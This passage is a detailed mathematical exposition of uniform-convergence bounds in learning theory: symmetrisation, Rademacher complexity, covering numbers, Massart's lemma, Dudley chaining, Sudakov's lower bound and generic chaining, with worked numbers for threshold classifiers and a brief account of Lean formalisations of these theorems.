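The inequality holds because $g$ can depend on the ghost sample on the right-hand side but not on the left. The right-hand side does not contain the population average, and it depends on each function only through its values at $2n$ points.

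### Step 4: random signs

The examples $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the two samples unchanged. The swap turns $g(z'_i)-g(z_i)$ into its negative for every $g$ at once. One can therefore toss a fair coin for each $i$ and swap the pair on tails without changing the expectation. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 1/2. Then

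$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{g}\frac1n\sum_i\big(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\big)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{g}\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\big(g(z'_i)-g(z_i)\big)\le2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{g}\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ig(z_i).$$

The last inequality follows from taking the supremum over the ghost terms and the sample terms separately. Reversing all the random signs doesn't change their distribution, so the two suprema have the same expectation.

The expectation over the signs alone, with the sample fixed, is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

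$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ig(z_i).$$

Its average over samples is the Rademacher complexity $\mathrm{Rad}_n(G)$, and steps 3 and 4 together give $\mathbb{E}\,\Phi\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(G)$. The signs are random, so the complexity measures how well the best member of the class can match noise. For a single function it is zero. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample can put a 1 wherever the sign is positive and a 0 elsewhere, so its complexity is 1/2. The bound on the mean gap is then 1, which is vacuous.

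Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson write that the link between this average and the largest gap had been known for a long time before Koltchinskii and others proposed the average as a measure of complexity. It is attractive because it depends on the sample and not on the unknown distribution $D$. Definitions vary; for example, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, take the absolute value of the signed sum and divide by $n/2$ instead of $n$, so their complexity is at least twice the one used here.

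Symmetrisation loses only a constant factor. In *Four Lectures on Empirical Process Theory*, Giessing (2018) proves that if each function is first centred by subtracting its mean, the expected largest absolute gap lies between half and twice the expected largest absolute value of the signed average. Szepesvari and Liu prove a version for probabilities instead of expectations by reversing one sign at a time.

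### Step 5: replacing each function by its cover element

Now hold the data fixed, so that only the signs are random. Take a smallest L1 cover $V$ of $G$ on $z_1,\dots,z_n$ at scale $\varepsilon$, and for each $g$ choose a vector $v$ in $V$ within $\varepsilon$ of it. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ig(z_i)=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iv_i+\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\big(g(z_i)-v_i\big)\le\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iv_i+\frac1n\sum_i|g(z_i)-v_i|.$$

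The last term is the empirical L1 distance between $g$ and $v$, so it is at most $\varepsilon$. The two sides are equal when every $\sigma_i$ matches the sign of $g(z_i)-v_i$, so no bound smaller than the L1 distance holds for every draw of the signs. An L2 or maximum-norm cover would also work, but it could be much larger.

Both problems from step 2 are now resolved. The cover may depend on the sample, because the signs are independent of the sample and are the only randomness left. The vectors can lack values at unseen points, because the expression contains no unseen points.

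### Step 6: Massart's finite-class lemma

What remains is the expected maximum of a signed average over a finite set. If every vector in $V$ has Euclidean length at most $L$, Massart's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\max_{v\in V}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iv_i\le\frac{L\sqrt{2\ln|V|}}{n}.$$

The proof again uses exponentials. Let $M$ be the maximum of $\sum_i\sigma_iv_i$ over $V$. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function) gives $e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}M}\le\mathbb{E}e^{\lambda M}$. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so

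$$e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}M}\le\sum_{v\in V}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{\lambda v_i}+e^{-\lambda v_i}}2\le|V|\,e^{\lambda^2L^2/2},$$

where the last inequality uses $(e^x+e^{-x})/2\le e^{x^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}M\le\ln|V|/\lambda+\lambda L^2/2$, and $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln|V|}/L$ minimises the right-hand side.

The losses lie between 0 and 1, and clipping the cover vectors to that range only brings them closer to the losses. Each vector then has length at most $\sqrt n$. Together with step 5 this gives, for every sample,

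$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)\le\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_1(\varepsilon,G,z_{1:n})}{n}}\right\}.$$

Kakade proves the same inequality for functions with values in $[-1,1]$. A coarser scale makes the first term larger and the second smaller, and taking the infimum over scales gives the tightest bound.

### Step 7: from the mean to a high-probability statement

So far the bound concerns only the mean of $\Phi$. McDiarmid's inequality, which the notes *Concentration of Measure* present as an extension of Hoeffding's inequality to more general functions, bounds the probability that $\Phi$ exceeds its mean by a given amount. If changing the $i$-th of $n$ independent inputs changes a function by at most $c_i$, whatever the other inputs are, then the probability that the function exceeds its mean by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_ic_i^2)$. To prove this, we reveal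 the inputs one at a time and track the function's expected value given the inputs revealed so far. Given the earlier inputs, revealing the $i$-th changes this expectation by a random amount with mean zero and range at most $c_i$. Hoeffding's lemma applies to each change, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Hoeffding's inequality.

Replacing one example changes every empirical average by at most $1/n$, so it changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$. The sum of the $c_i^2$ is $1/n$, and the probability that $\Phi$ exceeds its mean by $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Using the worst-case covering number over samples of size $n$, the complete bound is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

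$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_1(\varepsilon,G,n)}{n}}\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The covering number of the actual sample can replace the worst case with a small increase in the last term of the bound, which becomes $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Replacing one example also changes $\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)$ by at most $1/n$, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality bounds $\mathrm{Rad}_n(G)$ in terms of $\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)$.

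One could also estimate the complexity directly, without a cover. Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough for an accurate estimate. But the estimate requires finding the member of the class that best matches the signs, which they note is hard for the classes of most interest.

### Pollard's older tail bound

Pollard's theorem, from 1984, bounds the probability of a large gap without going through the mean. For functions with values in $[0,1]$ its usual form is

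$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{g\in G}|\mathbb{E}g-\hat{\mathbb{E}}g|>t\Big)\le8\,\mathbb{E}\big[N_1(t/8,G,z_{1:n})\big]\,e^{-nt^2/128}.$$

The constants come from the following steps.

1. If some $g$ has a gap above $t$, its ghost average is within $t/2$ of $\mathbb{E}g$ with probability at least 1/2, by Chebyshev's inequality, provided that $nt^2\ge2$. The two sample averages of $g$ then differ by more than $t/2$. Passing to the ghost sample therefore costs a factor of 2 and halves the threshold.
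2. Inserting signs and separating the two samples costs another factor of 2 and halves the threshold again, to $t/4$.
3. An L1 cover at scale $t/8$ uses up half of what is left, so some cover vector must have a signed average above $t/8$ in absolute value.
4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this for one vector is at most $2e^{-n(t/8)^2/2}=2e^{-nt^2/128}$, and the union bound multiplies it by the size of the cover.

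The three factors of 2 multiply to give 8. When $nt^2<2$, the right-hand side is above 7, so the bound holds trivially and the usual constants are correct.

Other bounds of this kind use covers on the sample and the ghost sample together. *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means* (Bartlett and Lugosi, 1998) gives Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 result for functions with values 0 and 1. The bound is $4e^{-nt^2/8}$ times the expected number of different patterns on $2n$ points, which replaces the L1 covering number.

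### Thresholds with 1,000 examples

For thresholds on 1,000 distinct points, an L1 cover at scale 0.01 has 48 members, because each vector covers 21 of the 1,001 patterns. Since $\ln48\approx3.87$, the complexity is at most $0.01+\sqrt{2\times3.87/1{,}000}\approx0.098$. At 95% confidence the last term of the bound is $\sqrt{\ln20/2{,}000}\approx0.039$. The gap is therefore at most $2\times0.098+0.039\approx0.235$. No other scale gives a smaller bound. Using one cover vector for each of the 1,001 patterns, with no approximation, gives 0.274.

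Pollard's bound gives about 0.93. At that level the cover scale is 0.116, five vectors are enough, and $8\times5\times e^{-1{,}000\times0.925^2/128}\approx0.05$.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applies only to thresholds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of the sample at or below a cut-off $t$ differs from the probability of an input at or below $t$ by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for all cut-offs at once, which is 0.043 here. When every true label is 0, a threshold classifier errs exactly on the inputs at or below its cut-off, so the inequality also bounds the gap between its population and empirical risks. The other bounds in the table hold for any labels. Hoeffding's two-sided bound for a single predictor has the same formula, so the bound is no larger for infinitely many thresholds than for one.

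| Bound for thresholds, $n=1{,}000$, 95% confidence | Largest gap | Sides |
|---|---:|---|
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0.043 | two |
| Steps 3, 4 and 7 with the exact Rademacher complexity | 0.088 | one |
| One L1 cover, losses shifted by 1/2 | 0.144 | one |
| Szepesvári and Chandak | 0.20 | one |
| One L1 cover, as in steps 3 to 7 | 0.235 | one |
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) | 0.31 | two |
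| Pollard | 0.93 | two |

We can compute the complexity exactly here because pattern $k$ has ones at the first $k$ points, so its signed sum is the position of a random walk after $k$ coin tosses. The complexity is the expected maximum of a 1,000-step walk, about 24.7, divided by 1,000. This gives 0.025, about a quarter of the bound from the cover.

### Where the slack arises

When every label is 0, the true 95% limit on the one-sided gap is very close to 0.039, so the one-cover bound is too large by about 0.196. The mean of the largest gap is about 0.020, and symmetrisation replaces this with twice the exact complexity, 0.049, which adds 0.03. McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.039 for fluctuations above the mean, where about 0.019 would be enough, so the excess here is 0.02. The remaining 0.147 or so comes from steps 5 and 6.

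Subtracting 1/2 from every loss recovers much of that. It leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, because $\sum_i\sigma_i/2$ has mean zero. The entries of the cover vectors then lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, which halves the bound on the vectors' length and therefore the term from Massart's lemma. The best scale is now 0.005, where the cover has 91 vectors, and the bound falls from 0.235 to 0.144. Bartlett and Mendelson's theorem for classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ has essentially this sharper constant. Szepesvári and Chandak (2023), in *Empirical Covering Number Bounds*, state a one-sided bound with the terms $2\varepsilon$ and $3\sqrt{\ln((2N_1(\varepsilon,G,n)+1)/\delta)/(2n)}$, which gives about 0.20 here.

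After this correction, the bound from the cover is still about 0.055 larger than the exact complexity. Massart's lemma sums exponentials over all 91 vectors as if they were unrelated, although neighbouring vectors are nearly the same. Step 5 also assumes the worst possible signs, although random signs would mostly cancel. For thresholds, the best one-cover bound shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, whereas the true gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Using covers at several scales removes the extra $\sqrt{\ln n}$ factor.

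Pollard's bound loses more because its proof repeatedly splits the threshold $t$. Its exponent is $nt^2/128$, compared with $2nt^2$ for a single function, and this ratio of 256 alone makes the resulting gap 16 times larger. The 1/2 shift also helps here, changing the 128 to 32 and reducing the result from 0.93 to 0.48. Bringing the unshifted bound down to 0.05 would take about 480,000 examples, compared with 738 for the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

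These bounds don't improve when the risk is small, although the average of a loss that is nearly always 0 fluctuates much less. Bartlett and Lugosi bound the gap relative to the square root of the risk. If the best predictor in the class has zero risk, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from the covering number. Their proof sandwiches each function between a cover element and a slightly raised copy of that element at every point of both samples, so it uses maximum-norm covers instead of L1 covers. They show that in the worst case over distributions this change of norm adds only logarithmic factors to the sample size.

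### What happens when a premise fails

Step 4 swaps one pair of examples and leaves the others alone, which is valid only if the draws are independent. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 rows contains ten distinct examples, each copied 100 times. Swapping a single row would break up a set of copies and change the joint distribution. With all labels 0, the largest gap for thresholds is above 0.37 in about 5% of such datasets, although the formula with $n=1{,}000$ gives 0.235. Uniform convergence can still hold for some dependent data. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (2010) extends it to ergodic processes for classes of limited richness, such as thresholds. The long-run averages of an ergodic process settle at the population average even though successive draws may depend on each other. However, ergodicity alone does not determine how quickly they settle,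 so the result gives no error bound for a given $n$.

If the deployment distribution $Q$ differs from $D$, the theorem still holds, but it bounds the risk under $D$, not under $Q$. For losses between 0 and 1, the risk under $Q$ exceeds the risk under $D$ by at most the total variation distance between $D$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A distance of 0.1 can add 10 percentage points to the error rate, and collecting more data from $D$ does not reduce this increase.

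The proof uses the assumption that the loss is bounded in the length of the vectors in step 6 and the $1/n$ in step 7. If the loss has range $\Delta$ instead of 1, the bound is $\Delta$ times larger, with the cover scale measured relative to $\Delta$. With no limit on the loss, the bound can fail even for a single function. Let the loss be 1,000,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. The population risk is 1, but 99.9% of samples of size 1,000 contain only zeros. The symmetrisation steps need a much weaker assumption than boundedness. As Giessing points out, once the data are fixed, the signed sum has tails that fall off as fast as those of a normal distribution, even if the original losses are heavy-tailed. But a few huge losses in the sample can make this sum very large. The theorem holds again if the loss is clipped, but only for the clipped loss.

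The class must also be fixed before the sample is seen. Suppose someone sees the sample and then picks a class with one member, whose loss is 0 at the sample points and 1 everywhere else. The covering number is 1, so the formula gives a gap of at most 0.039, but for continuously distributed data the gap is 1. The proof fails at step 4, because swapping an example with its ghost would also change the class. The bound still holds if the class is chosen from a list after seeing the sample, provided the list was fixed beforehand and each class gets a share of $\delta$. For 20 network designs with equal shares, the last term of the bound rises from 0.039 to 0.055.

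The last premise, measurability, is technical. A supremum over uncountably many functions may not be a random variable, and then its probabilities and expectation are undefined. Giessing avoids the problem by assuming that the class has a countable subset such that every function in the class is the pointwise limit of a sequence from that subset. Thresholds satisfy this, with rational cut-offs as the subset, and so do networks whose outputs depend continuously on their weights. On a computer with finite precision, the class is finite anyway. Dudley, Giné and Zinn also need measurability assumptions in *Uniform and Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Classes*, where they use an entropy condition to characterise the classes whose gaps shrink to zero uniformly over all distributions.

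A well-known counterexample shows that small covers are not enough. Under the continuum hypothesis, the numbers in $[0,1]$ can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. For each number $a$, let $g_a$ equal 1 at $a$ and its predecessors and 0 elsewhere. On any $n$ distinct points these functions produce at most $n+1$ nested patterns, so their covers are as small as those of thresholds. Under the uniform distribution every $g_a$ has mean 0, because a countable set has probability zero. But every sample has a last point $a$ in this order, and $g_a$ equals 1 on the whole sample, so the largest absolute gap is always 1. For any fixed sample, some ghost point comes after all the sample points with probability 1, and for any fixed ghost sample, some sample point comes after all the ghost points with probability 1. No joint probability is consistent with both, so the swap in step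 4 is not valid here.

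## Chaining, or using covers at many scales

The one-cover bound for thresholds has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$ because Massart's lemma treats the members of a cover as unrelated. In the cover of 91 vectors for 1,000 points, neighbouring vectors differ at 11 points, so their signed sums usually differ by about $\sqrt{11}\approx3.3$. The signed sum of a single vector, with 1/2 subtracted from every entry, has a standard deviation of about 16. Each sum is therefore a good estimate of its neighbours' sums.

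Chaining instead applies the lemma to the differences between successive approximations. A coarse cover first approximates each function using a small set of long vectors. Finer covers then add corrections from larger sets of shorter vectors.

### A chain for thresholds

We extend the sample to 1,024 points, which only adds patterns, so the largest signed sum cannot fall. We first approximate every threshold pattern by the constant 1/2, whose signed sum has mean zero. We then split the points into two halves and keep 1/2 only on the half that contains the cut-off. The other half gets its exact value, which is 1 if it lies to the left of the cut-off and 0 if it lies to the right. We repeat this on the half that still has the value 1/2, halving ten times in all.

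The $j$-th halving changes the approximation by 1/2 at $1{,}024/2^j$ points, and there are $2^j$ possible changes. By Massart's lemma, the expected largest signed sum among them is at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{1{,}024/2^j}\,\sqrt{2j\ln2}.$$

This bound is 13.3 for each of the first two halvings, 7.4 for the fifth and 1.9 for the tenth, even though the tenth has 1,024 possible changes. The ten bounds add up to 72.9. The final approximation is wrong by 1/2 at one point, which adds 0.5. Dividing the total of 73.4 by 1,000 gives a bound of 0.073 on the Rademacher complexity. A single cover gives 0.098, and the exact value is 0.025.

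Shifting the losses by 1/2 brought the one-cover bound down to 0.052, so the halving chain is worse than the best single cover here. A two-step chain, first to one of 16 blocks and then to a single point, also gives 0.052. Chaining starts to beat a single cover as $n$ grows. The halving chain gives at most about $2.4/\sqrt n$ however many points there are, because the lengths of the changes shrink much faster than the logarithm of their number grows.

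### Dudley's bound, step by step

The same argument works for any loss class $G$ with values in $[0,1]$. For a fixed sample, let $N_2(\varepsilon)$ be the L2 covering number of $G$ on that sample, and let $\|v\|=(\frac1n\sum_iv_i^2)^{1/2}$ be the length of a vector $v$. If every vector in a finite set $V$ has length at most $r$, Massart's lemma bounds the expected largest signed average over $V$ by $r\sqrt{2\ln|V|/n}$.

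1. **Covers.** Let $\varepsilon_j=2^{-j}$, and let $V_j$ be a smallest L2 cover of $G$ at scale $\varepsilon_j$. At scale 1 the zero vector covers everything, so take $V_0=\{0\}$. For each $g$, let $v_j$ be the nearest member of $V_j$.

2. **Links.** Write $g$ on the sample as a telescoping sum,
$$g=\sum_{j=1}^N(v_j-v_{j-1})+(g-v_N).$$
Each difference $v_j-v_{j-1}$ is a link of the chain.

3. **Length of a link.** Both ends of a link are close to $g$, so the triangle inequality gives $\|v_j-v_{j-1}\|\le\varepsilon_j+\varepsilon_{j-1}=3\varepsilon_j$.

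4. **Number of links.** Level $j$ has at most $|V_j|\,|V_{j-1}|\le N_2(\varepsilon_j)^2$ different links. By Massart's lemma, the expected largest signed average among them is at most
$$3\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{4\ln N_2(\varepsilon_j)}n}=6\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_2(\varepsilon_j)}n}.$$

5. **Remainder.** The signed average of $g-v_N$ is at most $\varepsilon_N$, whatever the signs.

6. **From a sum to an integral.** The covering number does not increase with the scale. On the interval from $\varepsilon_{j+1}$ to $\varepsilon_j$, whose width is $\varepsilon_j/2$, the function $\sqrt{\ln N_2(\varepsilon)}$ is therefore at least $\sqrt{\ln N_2(\varepsilon_j)}$. The bound for level $j$ is then at most $12/\sqrt n$ times the integral over that interval.

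7. **Cut-off.** Given $\alpha\le1/4$, let $N$ be the largest number with $\varepsilon_{N+1}\ge\alpha$. The integral then stays above $\alpha$, and the remainder satisfies $\varepsilon_N<4\alpha$. For larger $\alpha$, the term $4\alpha$ alone exceeds 1 and there is nothing to prove.

Adding everything up gives Dudley's entropy integral bound, which holds for every cut-off $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

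$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)\le\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N_2(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon+4\alpha.$$

The derivation only uses scales up to 1/2. With external covers, the rest of the integral is zero because the constant vector 1/2 is within 1/2 of every function. Richard Dudley published the integral in 1967 for Gaussian processes, which are families of jointly normal random variables. He later pointed out that Vladimir Sudakov had stated and proved the result first.

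The original integral ran down to scale zero, which can make it infinite. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) gives a refined version with the cut-off $\alpha$. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) uses the unaveraged Euclidean distance, so the same bound becomes $4\alpha/\sqrt n$ plus $12/n$ times an integral from $\alpha$ to $\sqrt n$.

The factor 4 matters when good covers exist only above some scale. For example, suppose the class takes all $2^n$ combinations of the values $\pm\alpha$ on the sample. The zero vector covers it at scale $\alpha$, and its complexity is exactly $\alpha$, so the factor cannot be less than 1. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) reduced the factor to 1. The difficulty is in step 3, where the bound on a link's length tends to $2\alpha$ as the scales approach $\alpha$.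 The paper's proof moves each new approximation towards the previous one. If $g$ lies within $R$ of the old centre and within $r<R$ of the new one, the new centre can move to within $\sqrt{R^2-r^2}$ of the old one and still cover every such $g$ at radius $r$. For radii of 0.11 and 0.10, the link is then at most 0.046 long instead of 0.21. The resulting bound has a larger constant in front of its integral, which uses covers at the scales $\alpha+t^2$.

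### Machine-checked proofs

At least two projects have proved versions of Dudley's theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves the bound above with the same constants, 4 and 12, and an integral that stops at half the largest length in the class. It also proves symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality, so its library contains the main steps from random signs to a high-probability bound on the gap. The Dudley bound concerns the largest signed average, whereas the gap theorem uses its absolute value. Textbooks often skip this difference, but the library has separate lemmas for moving between the two.

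Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, proved a more general theorem for sub-Gaussian processes. These are families of random variables in which the difference between any two members has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable whose standard deviation is proportional to the distance between them. Random signs and normal weights both give such processes. The theorem's constant is $12\sqrt2$. Its integral runs down to zero and must be finite, so the theorem does not cover classes that need a cut-off.

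Researchers planned the proofs, and Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote much of the Lean code. The project has about 30,000 lines and took about 500 hours of supervised work. The researchers caught three false target statements that the AI's checks had missed. One required a bound on the ratio $N(\varepsilon)/N(2\varepsilon)$, which did not follow from the assumptions. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but people still have to check that the statement is the intended one.

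### Why the links need L2 distances

The one-cover proof needed only L1 distances because it assumed the worst possible signs when bounding each approximation error. Chaining assumes the worst signs only for the remainder. For the links, it relies on random signs cancelling, and the amount left after cancellation depends on L2 length. The signed sum $\sum_i\sigma_ia_i$ has variance $\sum_ia_i^2$. The Khintchine inequality, which Giessing proves for sub-Gaussian variables, extends this to higher moments. For $p\ge2$, the $p$-th root of the sum's $p$-th absolute moment lies between the Euclidean length of $a$ and a constant times $\sqrt p$ times that length.

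Suppose a link equals 1 at 100 of 10,000 points and 0 at the others. Its L1 length is 0.01 and its L2 length is 0.1. The signed sum has a standard deviation of 10, so the signed average has a standard deviation of 0.001, which is the L2 length divided by $\sqrt n$. Using the L1 length instead would give 0.0001, which is ten times too small.

Dudley's bound remains valid when covers are measured in a distance larger than L$_2$. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) states it for every averaged L$_p$ distance with $p\ge2$, including the maximum norm. Since $d_2\le\sqrt{d_1}$ for losses in $[0,1]$, L$_1$ covers can also be used by replacing $\ln N_2(\varepsilon)$ with $\ln N_1(\varepsilon^2)$ in the integral.

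### How much faster the bound shrinks

The benefit of chaining depends on how quickly the entropy grows at fine scales. The table assumes that the L1 and L2 entropies grow at the same rate, and it omits constant factors.

| Entropy at scale $\varepsilon$ | Best single scale | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{d\ln(n/d)/n}$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
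| $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}\ln n$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p>2$ | $n^{-1/(p+2)}$ | $n^{-1/p}$ |

The top row describes classes with about $d$ parameters. The integral of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ from 0 to 1 is finite, about 0.886, so no cut-off is needed and the logarithm disappears. For binary classifiers, $d$ is instead the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. Alon and colleagues describe how chaining, together with sharper covering bounds, reduced the number of examples needed for accuracy $t$ at a fixed confidence level from order $d\ln(1/t)/t^2$ to order $d/t^2$.

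The second row applies to Lipschitz functions on an interval, for which chaining reaches the rate of a single fixed function.

When the entropy is $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the integrand is $1/\varepsilon$, so every halving of the scale contributes equally and the integral grows like $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The best cut-off, $\alpha=3/\sqrt n$, gives the bound $\frac{12}{\sqrt n}(1+\ln\frac{\sqrt n}3)$, while the best single scale gives $2.38\,n^{-1/4}$.

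When $p>2$, the finest scales dominate and the integral diverges at zero. The cut-off then determines the rate, and chaining improves less on a single cover as $p$ rises. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, where $p=10$, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many examples with a single cover and 1,024 times as many with chaining.

### What the constants cost

A bound with a better rate can still be larger for a realistic number of examples. For thresholds at $n=1{,}000$, L2 covers made of patterns have about $1/(2\varepsilon^2)$ members, so the integral is 0.886 and Dudley's bound is $12\times0.886/\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx0.34$. The smallest L2 covers, whose members need not be patterns, reduce it to about 0.26. A single L1 cover gives 0.098. With the constants as stated, even chaining with the smallest L2 covers gives a smaller bound for thresholds than the single cover only when $n$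 exceeds about $10^{27}$.

Much of this comes from using a general formula. In the halving chain, each approximation determines the one before it, so level $j$ has as many links as approximations. The general proof allows for the square of that number. It also bounds each link's length by the triangle inequality and loses up to another factor of 2 when it replaces the sum with an integral. For a particular class, it is often possible to build a better chain by hand.

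For richer classes, chaining becomes worthwhile at smaller sample sizes. If the entropy is exactly $\varepsilon^{-2}$, Dudley's bound is 0.54 at $n=10{,}000$, while the single-scale bound is 0.24. The two are equal at about 1.6 million examples, and at $n=10^8$ Dudley's bound is 0.011 and the single-scale bound is 0.024.

Even 0.011 can be far too high. Linear predictors with weights and inputs of length at most 1 have entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, but we can bound their complexity without covers. The largest signed average over all such weights is the length of the vector $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, whose mean square is at most $1/n$. The complexity is therefore at most $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.0001 at $n=10^8$. Sonoda and colleagues checked this bound in Lean too.

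### Neither bound always wins

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, note that neither the one-scale L1 bound nor the L2 chaining bound is always smaller, even ignoring constants, because the one-scale bound can use the weaker L1 distance while chaining can use every scale. For entropy $d\varepsilon^{-2}$, they find a chaining bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms, and a one-scale L2 bound of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$.

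Their example in the other direction has one common input, on which every loss is 0, and at least $8n$ equally likely rare inputs with small total probability $p$. The class contains a function for every pattern of zeros and ones on the rare inputs. One of these functions has loss 1 on exactly the rare inputs missing from the sample, so its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is at least $7p/8$. The expected largest gap is of order $p$, and so is the one-scale bound, because every function is within L1 distance of about $p$ from the zero function. The L2 distance is of order $\sqrt p$, and Li and Xu prove that their chaining bound is also of this order. With $p=n^{-1/4}$, the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and the chaining bound only like $n^{-1/8}$. Reducing the gap tenfold therefore takes $10^4$ times as many examples, while reducing the bound tenfold takes $10^8$ times as many.

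This result depends on Li and Xu's distance, which adds the average over the population to the average over the sample. Their entropy therefore counts all the rare inputs, of which there are more than $n$. Dudley's bound as stated above uses only the sample, which contains about $np$ rare inputs. Its covers have at most about $2^{np}$ members, and one vector is enough at scales above $\frac12\sqrt p$. The bound is then at most about $5p$, which has the right order. The square-root loss therefore applies to chaining with distances that include the population, not to the classical integral.

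### Sudakov's lower bound

All the bounds so far are upper limits, and they might greatly overstate the complexity of a class. Sudakov's inequality restricts how far this can go. Replace the random signs with independent standard normal weights $w_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_w\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nw_ig(z_i)\ge\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,\sup_{\varepsilon>0}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln N_2(\varepsilon)},$$

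where $c$ can be 0.47. To prove it, take a largest packing of the class at scale $\varepsilon$, which has at least $N_2(\varepsilon)$ members. Their weighted averages are jointly normal, and the difference between any two has a standard deviation above $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. A comparison theorem for normal variables states that spreading the variables further apart cannot lower their expected maximum. That maximum is therefore at least as large as for independent variables with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2n}$, whose pairwise differences have a standard deviation of exactly $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. The expected maximum of $M$ independent standard normal variables is at least $0.67\sqrt{\ln M}$, which gives the result.

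Converting a bound from normal weights back to random signs can weaken it by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Consider the functions that equal 1 at one sample point and 0 at the others. With random signs, their largest sum is at most 1, but with normal weights it is close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, the typical size of the largest weight.

Dudley's upper bound adds up $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln N_2(\varepsilon)}$ over the scales $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$, while Sudakov's lower bound takes only the largest of these terms. Only scales above about $1/\sqrt n$ matter, because the remainder below that is no larger than the random error for a single function. This leaves about 14 scales at $n=10^8$. Multiplying this number by the constants in the two bounds and by the factor lost in returning to signs gives roughly 1,000. Apart from the small remainder, the chaining sum can exceed the true complexity by at most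 this factor, which grows only like a power of $\ln n$.

Covering numbers on the sample therefore estimate the gap of the worst function in a class to within constant and logarithmic factors. If the entropy is large, some function in the class matches random signs well. The reverse symmetrisation inequality then implies that the expected largest gap is also large, apart from a correction of order $1/\sqrt n$ for centring the losses. So if a covering bound exceeds a trained network's gap by a factor of a million, most of the excess must arise because the estimate of the covering number is too high or because the trained network generalises much better than the worst function in its class. A more careful chaining argument cannot remove either source of excess.

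### Generic chaining

Even for Gaussian processes, Dudley's integral can exceed the expected maximum by more than a constant factor. One example uses independent normal variables $X_2,X_3,\dots$ with mean zero, where $X_k$ has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\ln k}$. The expected maximum stays bounded however many variables there are, because their standard deviations shrink fast enough. At scale $\varepsilon$, zero covers every variable with standard deviation below $\varepsilon$, but most of the other roughly $e^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ variables need a cover member each. So $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, and the integral diverges.

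The integral fails here because it charges every variable for the full size of the cover at every scale. Generic chaining lets the charge vary, much as a union bound can divide $\delta$ unevenly over a countable class. It spreads a total weight of 1 over the class by means of a probability distribution $\pi$, and charges $f$ for the weight near it. In the example, $X_k$ can have a weight proportional to $1/k^2$. Its charge is then about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{\ln k}$, so the product stays bounded. In general, the Fernique–Talagrand integral is

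$$\inf_\pi\,\sup_f\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}}\,d\varepsilon,$$

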